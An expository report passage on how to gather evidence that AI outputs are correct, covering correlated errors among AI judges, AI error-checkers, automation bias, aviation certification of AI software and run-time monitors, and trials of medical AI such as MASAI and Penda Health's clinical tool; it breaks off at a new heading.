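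A panel of AI judges therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel carries about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For their ten main judges, ρ was 0.206, so the panel was worth about 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but ρ was 0.56 and the three were worth only 1.4. They all erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Judging proofs or code may give different figures.

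Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Polling several models is therefore better for finding questions that a person should check than for deciding the answers.

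### What AI checkers find and miss

AI checkers already find many mistakes that authors and referees missed. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. The model first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, then rechecked its findings to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Most were minor, so a flag alone is little reason to distrust a paper's conclusions.

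The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. The other 53 were false alarms, nearly one per paper. Some came from unusual notation, and others from faulty text extraction, which in one case dropped a square root. The researchers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the checker had labeled 62 of those substantive too. One mistake invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

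The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The 83% figure may be too high, because they graded the flags themselves and chose only papers in which the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake. In cleaner papers, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports a test in which a mathematician had AI check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. With only five cases, the true share of correct flags could be as low as 55%. One of the five was his own paper, and he already had doubts about the section in question. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

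False alarms can also enter the data that developers use to train checkers. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had models write proofs that paired each sentence with a matching step in Lean. If Lean rejected a step and a second model attributed the rejection to a mathematical error, they labelled that sentence and all later ones incorrect. Claude Opus 5 then read 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

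Often the mathematics in these proofs was sound, and the Lean step had failed for a technical reason. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the types of failure most prone to this. In the two largest types they kept, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Opus 5 can be wrong too, so these figures are estimates. But when Lean rejects a step, that is much weaker evidence about the written argument than when it accepts a faithful translation.

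On a test set of 200 such proofs, four leading models all mislabelled the same 26. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates of 20–28% would predict less than one proof that all four mislabelled. Some of the 26 reflect the test's conventions, such as marking the last step of an unfinished proof as wrong, so the models share fewer real mistakes than this comparison suggests.

### What people find and miss

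Human reviewers miss many errors even when no AI is involved. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues reported sending papers with nine planted major errors each to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training made little difference. These were flaws in medical studies, so the result can't be compared directly with the AI checker's 60%.

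People may do worse when they see a machine's answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that usually announced events but failed to announce some of them. These students responded to only 59% of the unannounced events, while students with the same instruments but no aid responded to 97% of those events.

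Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time, and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%. Even the experts made many more errors, so a specialist's approval of an AI's answer is not an independent check. Reviewers can guard against this bias by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's, but this takes about as long as doing the work without AI.

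Relying on AI may also erode the skill that checking requires. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after.

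Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London replied that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so a heavier workload could explain the fall. The study was observational, and the patients may also have differed. Detection was 25.3% in the later examinations that used AI, also below the earlier rate, though that difference could be chance. If it is real, something other than lost skill may have changed. The study doesn't establish that AI made doctors worse, but it is a good reason to keep testing them without AI.

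### More output than reading time

Checking by people also stops working when there is too much to read. Submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, according to Bianchi and colleagues. In *ProofForum*, the mathematician Trombetti (2026) warns that AI may soon produce more mathematics than people can read. He proposes a public site where mathematicians get credit for finding gaps and repairing proofs. That would give people a reason to check, but it can't increase the number of specialists. Trombetti has submitted AI-written papers to the site without checking every detail, so the site also adds to what people have to read.

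An AI checker can reduce reviewers' work by choosing which outputs they read. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, and a checker flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 3% of the correct ones. Reviewers then read about 59 outputs, of which 30 are wrong. If they recognise and repair all 30, the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and they have read only about 6% of the outputs. But 20 errors remain among the outputs nobody has read, and they are the ones the checker is worst at finding. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample of unflagged outputs.

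### Making a check stronger

Adding a different method of checking is usually the most effective improvement. In the example with correlated errors, 2.75% of outputs were wrong and passed. Adding a method that independently catches only half of every kind of error would reduce this to about 1.4%, whereas adding a copy of the first checker would reduce it to 2.53%. Running a program, testing a formula numerically and checking a proof in Lean are all different methods from asking another model to read the text.

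AI checkers with different designs or suppliers may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident mistakes. Before paying for an additional checker, a user should run it on errors that the existing one missed.

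An organiser can estimate how much a reviewer, human or AI, misses by adding known errors to some outputs and counting how many the reviewer finds. The organiser then removes all the planted errors before anyone uses the work. A small test gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones, so it is better to reuse mistakes that the same producer has made before. It is also better to include correct outputs, so that the test measures false alarms.

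Attaching evidence to each claim saves the most reading time. Castillo-Ramirez needs only minutes to check an objection that a lemma fails for n = 2, but could need weeks to certify every proof in a paper. A working reproducer likewise saves time for the reader of a bug report.

A checker, whether a person or an AI system, can give much stronger evidence that an output is wrong than that it is right. One counterexample refutes a claimed theorem, but unless the checker can supply a formal proof, the value of a "no errors found" report depends on how often the checker misses errors.

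## Evidence for use in aviation

Nobody can review an autopilot's corrections one by one, so aviation authorities want most of the evidence for a new function before anyone flies on an aircraft that uses it. These authorities include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

### Hazard classes and the one-in-a-billion target

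A manufacturer first lists the ways each function could fail and classes each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines how often the failure may happen and how much work has to go into the software. For airliners, the classes are roughly as follows:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
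| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

Regulators derived the strictest rate from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure cause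 a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

These rates suit hardware because engineers can measure how often a pump breaks and calculate the chance that two break on the same flight. A software fault is a design mistake, and every copy of the program contains it from the start, so a backup computer running the same program may fail at the same moment. For software, authorities accept a set amount of care, defined by a design assurance level from A to E, in place of a measured failure rate. Nobody has shown that meeting all 71 objectives for Level A produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours.

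### From requirement to code

DO-178C, the standard that lists these objectives, dates from 2011. Engineers turn the system's requirements into software requirements, and refine those until a programmer could write the code without asking for more information. They must also maintain traceability by linking every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify code that has no requirement, because nobody has considered what it might do in flight.

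Suppose the requirement is to warn the pilots when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. The code could be

```
if (height_ft < 500 && !wheels_down) warn();
```

At Level A, the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For a warning that should sound when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, three tests are enough. The warning should sound at 400 feet with the wheels up, and stay silent at 600 feet with the wheels up and at 400 feet with the wheels down. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, although the conditions have 1,024 combinations. A coverage tool then reports any code that the tests never exercised, which means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

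All this is verification, which can't correct a bad specification. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major". The software worked as specified, but in 2018 and 2019 faulty sensor readings triggered the function on two flights, and 346 people died.

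### What a fleet's record can show

Flying experience can't replace this design evidence. By the rule of three, a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. Suppose that 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year:

10,000 × 3,000 = 30 million hours a year

3 billion / 30 million = 100 years

The same fleet would need less than four days to provide enough evidence that a function meets the limit for "major" failures, and a year for "hazardous" ones. Only the limit for "catastrophic" failures is too low to test this way. A function that failed ten times as often as that limit allows would still have a 74% chance of not failing in the fleet's first year.

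Before approval, there is no fleet in service to provide operating data. A test programme of 3,000 hours supports a claim of one failure in 1,000 hours, but the target failure rate is a million times lower. Many of the hours also provide no useful evidence, because a collision-avoidance system does very little until another aircraft comes close. Approval therefore has to be based on how the manufacturer designed and checked the function, and that judgement can later be checked against the in-service record.

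### AI that helps to write avionics software

A company can already use AI to write flight software, as long as it checks the result through the ordinary process. If a language model drafts the warning code above, engineers still review it against the requirement, run the tests and measure their coverage. The authority assesses the code and the evidence, so it matters little whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

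If nobody checks a tool's output, the tool itself needs evidence that it works correctly. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to provide this evidence, a process called tool qualification. It is strictest for tools that could put a fault into the flight software, such as a code generator whose output nobody reviews. For Level A software, qualifying such a generator takes about as much rigour as the flight software itself. The requirements are much lower for a tool that could only miss a fault, such as one that measures test coverage. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

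It would be very hard to qualify a language model as a code generator whose output goes unchecked, because DO-330 calls for requirements and traceability for the tool's own software. It is easier to let the model propose code and have people and conventional tools check it, but this limits how much work the model saves. If writing code were a fifth of the work on a project, a model that wrote all of it would cut the total by a fifth at most.

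Having the same model write both the code and the tests is riskier. For many Level A objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking. Two copies of one model might formally count as author and checker, but they could misread a requirement in the same way, just as separate coding agents drew the same wrong circle. People, rather than the model, should therefore at least derive the expected test results from the requirements.

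DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. A company that uses proofs this way has to show that its method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and has to justify every assumption. Airbus used proofs in place of some tests of individual routines on the A380. AI could make such proofs much cheaper, but some testing on the real flight computer would still be necessary, because the proofs assume that the processor works correctly.

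### Why a trained network doesn't fit the standard

Approving a trained model that acts in flight is much harder. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera picture, for example, is a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts its weights, perhaps a million numbers, until the network's answers match a set of labelled pictures.

The requirement "find the runway" is clear to a pilot, but engineers can't refine it into rules about the brightness of individual pixels, so companies train a network instead of writing a program. The network therefore lacks the detailed requirements that DO-178C expects, and engineers can't trace its individual weights to requirements. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes the intended behaviour as being in the training data, which engineers have difficulty linking to higher-level requirements or showing to be complete.

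Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but almost useless. Processing a single picture can run every line of the code that does the multiplying, so one test may cover all of it without showing how the network will handle the next picture. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can also alter a network's answer.

The difficulty with neural networks is predicting their output for a new input. EASA rejects the common explanation that the problem is nondeterminism, since a network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it gets the same input. Ordinary development assurance still works for the system around the network and for the code that runs it.

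The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies the same gap. Conventional methods depend on a designer being able to explain every aspect of the design, but nobody designs an AI model's weights. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. EASA considers learning AI incompatible with current certification because the software in flight would no longer be the software the authority approved.

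### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the missing steps with learning assurance, a set of checks on the data and the training. The company first defines the operating conditions in which the network may act, such as daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. It then collects pictures that represent those conditions and divides them into three sets. Engineers use one set to train the network, another to choose settings such as the network's size, and the third, which played no part in development, to test the result. They often have to compress the trained network to fit the aircraft's computer, so they also check that the installed version still behaves like the one they tested.

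Covering even a modest range of operating conditions takes a lot of data. Suppose a company distinguishes five levels of visibility, four times of day, six states of the runway surface, ten types of runway and five approach angles, which makes 6,000 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in every combination would take 300 pictures without an error for each, or 1.8 million in total. The pictures also have to come from different approaches. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300 in ten seconds, but they all show the same runway in the same light, so the network will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong.

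An error rate of 1% is also far from one failure in a billion hours. Learning assurance can show that a company trained and tested its network carefully, but there is still no generally accepted way to turn this into the confidence that a Level A function needs. In its roadmap, EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, and calls for other measures to deal with the remaining risk.

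### Run-time monitors

One such measure is a run-time monitor, a simpler, separately checked system that takes over when the main system leaves safe limits. Suppose a network commands a dangerous descent once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop it once in a million such cases. The combined rate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a billion hours

The network can then be fairly unreliable, and only the monitor needs the hard evidence. Engineers can write precise requirements for the monitor, put it through DO-178C and perhaps prove its logic correct.

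The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. An aircraft descending at 15 metres per second loses 30 metres if the backup takes two seconds to react. It loses about another 46 metres while levelling off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The monitor must therefore intervene at least 76 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the measured height. If the margin is too large, the monitor will interrupt normal landings, and the crew may want to switch it off.

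The US Air Force has used this principle on F-16 fighters since 2014. A conventional program predicts the aircraft's path, pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, and then returns control to the pilot. The program monitors a human, whose behavior is also hard to specify. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

The multiplication above is valid only if the network and the monitor fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can make both fail at once. Some functions also have no simple check. For example, a monitor can compare the network's runway position with satellite navigation, but an aircraft that always had a good enough satellite position would have little need for the network. Monitors are most useful for functions where unsafe behavior is easy to define, even if correct behavior is hard to define.

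### An approved system on the borderline

ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, shows how hard it can be to say whether an aircraft uses machine learning. The FAA says in its roadmap that the "weighted risk models" in ACAS X were "developed through machine learning". But in flight, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, relies on a table computed in advance.

For each combination of heights, climb rates and time to the closest approach, the table gives the expected cost of each possible instruction. Suppose that a collision costs 10,000 points and an alert costs 10. If saying nothing leaves a 2% chance of collision and "climb" leaves 0.1%, the expected costs are

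Say nothing: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200

Climb: 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20

The system tells the pilots to climb. If the chances were 0.05% and 0.01%, the costs would be 5 and 11, and it would give no instruction. The developers' computer worked backwards from the moment of closest approach, using the costs for each second to calculate those for the second before.

Engineers wrote the probability model from which ACAS Xa's table was computed by optimisation, and the aircraft carries no neural network. ACAS Xa doesn't use machine learning in the narrower sense of a program that learns from examples. The table never changes in flight, engineers can look up any entry, and conventional software reads it. The approval of ACAS Xa is therefore good evidence that authorities will accept behaviour a computer worked out, but weak evidence that they will soon accept a trained network.

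The lookup table for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that some of these networks obeyed certain safety rules for every input in a given range, and found inputs that made networks break other rules. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took a few measurements, such as distance and speed, as inputs. The same approach can't easily prove that a network finds runways, because nobody can specify exactly which images contain one.

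### What the regulators have published

EASA sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people. Its roadmap gives the following forecasts for first approvals, which come from industry and are not formal targets:

| Level | Role of the AI | Forecast for first approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | 2025 |
| 2 | Acts under a person's oversight | About 2035 |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | 2035 or later |
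| Full autonomy | Operates without human oversight | After 2050 |

EASA's 2026 paper adds a Level 0, for AI that processes information without any link to a decision.

Level 1 systems leave the decision to the pilot, but they can still pose risks because pilots are open to automation bias too. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a Level 1 system, FOR-DEC AI, which Kairós Aeroespacial demonstrated at an EASA event in September 2026. It helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

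Several dates in the roadmap have slipped. Draft guidance on Level 3 was due in 2025, but EASA (2026) published it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Finished guidance for Levels 1 and 2 was due in 2026, but EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the agency's decision on its general AI specifications for 2027.

EASA published the first proposal for those specifications on time, on 10 November 2025. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but according to AVweb, comments closed in March, and in September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. The 2026 plan scheduled it for the first quarter, but EASA had not published it by September.

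It is less clear whether the first Level 1 approval came in 2025, as forecast. EASA's September 2026 paper says people are exploring AI to help pilots and air traffic controllers, but it names no approved system. This doesn't rule out an approval, but EASA would have had good reason to mention one.

The FAA has committed to fewer dates. Its roadmap says that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, and that the agency will start with lower-risk uses and learn from them. Until a general method exists, applicants must agree on one with the FAA for each project. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency expected to issue a policy statement towards the end of 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss approval early. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, so no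 new certification policy on AI was out for consultation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a US research report on work that ended in September 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

Both regulators hope to rely on industry standards. The most important, ARP6983/ED-324, is a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe. It describes how to develop and approve aircraft and air traffic products that contain machine learning, beginning with models whose training ends before installation. The project had missed target dates and was still a draft in 2025. Its status in late 2026 is uncertain, and EASA's September paper doesn't mention it. Applicants shouldn't plan around the standard until a final edition is published and their authority has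 accepted it.

### The cost of caution

Developers argue that slow approval also leads to deaths. The Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for US manufacturers, says in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that AI could make individual aircraft and the whole aviation system safer. The association's members would profit from faster approval, but EASA agrees that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't.

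The history of ACAS Xa supports the developers' complaint. Its industry standard appeared in 2018. EASA began work on the European rule change in December 2019, and the European Commission adopted it more than five years later, in March 2025, even though ACAS Xa has no neural network. New kinds of aircraft face similar delays. The approval of electric air taxis has taken years, and *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would speed it up.

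Whether keeping out a new system saves lives depends on how often it fails. Suppose that an AI function would prevent one fatal accident a year in the fleet of 10,000 aircraft. At a rate of one fatal accident per ten million flight hours, its own failures would cause three a year, and it would do more harm than good. At one per 100 million hours, its failures would cause about one every three years, and it would save lives overall, although it would miss the target of one per billion hours by a factor of ten. The developers are therefore right that the target can keep out a system that would make flying safer.

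But a regulator would struggle to tell these two systems apart. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 million takes 300 million hours without a failure, or ten years of flying by the whole fleet. If the regulator guesses wrong, passengers are the ones harmed. I think the regulators are right to keep the target for functions that can crash an aircraft, and the developers have a stronger case for functions that can't.

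The FAA's plan to start with lower-risk uses would allow some of those gains sooner. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Wes Ryan, a panellist at an industry discussion, expects machine learning to enter service first in business aviation, as most advanced flight systems did. If a thousand business jets each flew 400 hours a year, one year without a failure would give 400,000 hours of evidence, enough to support the limit for "major" failures. Supporting the limit for "hazardous" failures would take 75 years without one.

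## Evidence for use in medicine

Medicine has no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Doctors miss diagnoses and choose wrong treatments often enough that an AI system with a noticeable error rate may still improve care. The usual standard is therefore whether patients do better with the system than without it. Evidence for that builds up in stages:

1. Accuracy on stored cases with known answers.
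2. Accuracy on new patients in ordinary clinics.
3. The effect on what clinicians decide.
4. The effect on patients in randomised trials.
5. Monitoring after approval.

A system can do well at any of these stages and fail at the next.

### From stored cases to new patients

AI systems are easy to test on stored cases, but the results can overstate how well they would perform in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of AI that reads mammograms. When AI systems and radiologists classified the same prepared set of images, the AI did better, with a 0.87 chance of ranking a random image with cancer above a random one without, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. But the AI did only about as well as radiologists had when assessing consecutive women in real screening programmes. Prepared sets usually contain a far higher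 proportion of cancers than screening clinics see, and radiologists may read differently when their answers don't affect a patient.

The drop can be much larger. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the health-records company that makes the model, had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same scale, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers found a value of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

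The best-known test on new patients led to the first US authorisation of an AI system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes it, and his colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites for their *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures, and a specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

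Among the 819 people with usable results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (the target was 85%) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (the target was 82.5%). The 95% confidence interval for detection extended down to 81.8%, so the true detection rate could have been slightly below the target. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, judged against a similar standard, detected 33% to 73% of cases. The comparison is indirect because the ophthalmologists examined different patients.

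Use of AI eye screening grew slowly after its authorisation in April 2018. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted 15,097 US insurance claims for it up to mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes. Where clinics use it, the main benefit may be convenience. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI examination had their eyes examined within six months, compared with 22% of those referred. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the AI examination helped preserve eyesight.

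Conditions in the clinic also affect how useful an accurate system is. When Google tried a similar system in Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because of bad lighting, and nurses had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere. A test on stored images of good quality would not have revealed this problem.

### The MASAI mammography trial

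Another difficulty with screening is that it can take two years to learn that a reader missed a cancer. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a woman has had a clear result, include tumours that the readers overlooked and others that grew quickly afterwards.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later developed interval cancers. One of the researchers worked for the system's manufacturer. In 19% of cases, the system gave its highest risk score and marked the right place, and radiologists could see at least faint signs there in hindsight. This suggested that AI could prevent up to a fifth of interval cancers, but the study couldn't show whether radiologists would act on the AI's marks, or how many healthy women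 they would call back if they did.

Lång then led MASAI, a trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden's ordinary screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and all of them could see the AI's marks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began.

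| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed what it was designed to show, that AI-supported reading is not appreciably worse than reading by two radiologists.

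The improvement in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Had interval cancers stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised it to

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, and finding more of those raises sensitivity without helping patients. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a benefit, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

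Results from routine use in Germany also favor AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women, and radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. This study and MASAI are about the strongest evidence for any use of AI in medicine.

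The software has usually changed by the time such evidence is available. MASAI used version 1.7 of an AI system called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

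### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians may ignore, misread or only partly follow a language model's advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had access evidently gained little from the model's accuracy because they didn't know when to rely on it.

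Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has taken a language model through more of the stages than almost anyone. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and comments on possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Penda first audited an early version for safety on 100 random cases. Even if an audit of that size finds no serious errors, they could still occur in 3% of cases.

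Penda and OpenAI then studied a new version in about 40,000 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Doctors judged these errors from the visit records, so a tool that makes clinicians write better notes can improve the ratings even if patients get the same care.

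In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 patients whose officers did not (2.0%).

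Adjusting for the clinic and the clinician reversed the direction of the difference. The odds of failure were then 23% lower with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. The effect was likely between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

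Some of the benefit in the trial may also have been lost because clinicians often didn't follow the tool's advice fully. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious kind. It considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of them. A better model would not have helped much with alerts that clinicians didn't act on.

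Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, identified as Njeri, who says the tool prompted her to find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Her account shows that the tool can help, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

Randomised trials of language models have been more successful when the aim was to save time. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), patients at two Chinese hospitals talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received the chatbot's summary. Consultations were 29% shorter than in the control group. The time saved is useful, but it isn't evidence that the diagnoses were correct.

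### Patients who ask a chatbot

A patient who uses a language model without a clinician has to supply the right information and interpret the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in Britain (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each person read a description of a medical situation and had to decide what might be wrong and whether, and how urgently, to seek care. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. They did no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

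Some users left out important symptoms, and others received several suggestions and picked a wrong one. The models were already old when the study appeared. Newer ones may generate better questions, but a high score on medical exam questions wouldn't show whether they do.

A more recent product has also given wrong triage advice. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Health 60 written cases under varying conditions and compared its advice with that of three doctors. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the doctors considered necessary. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but did worse where the danger was less obvious. The study doesn't show what real patients would have typed or done, but it does show that a system already released to the public can fail even simple tests on written cases.

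### How many consultations it takes

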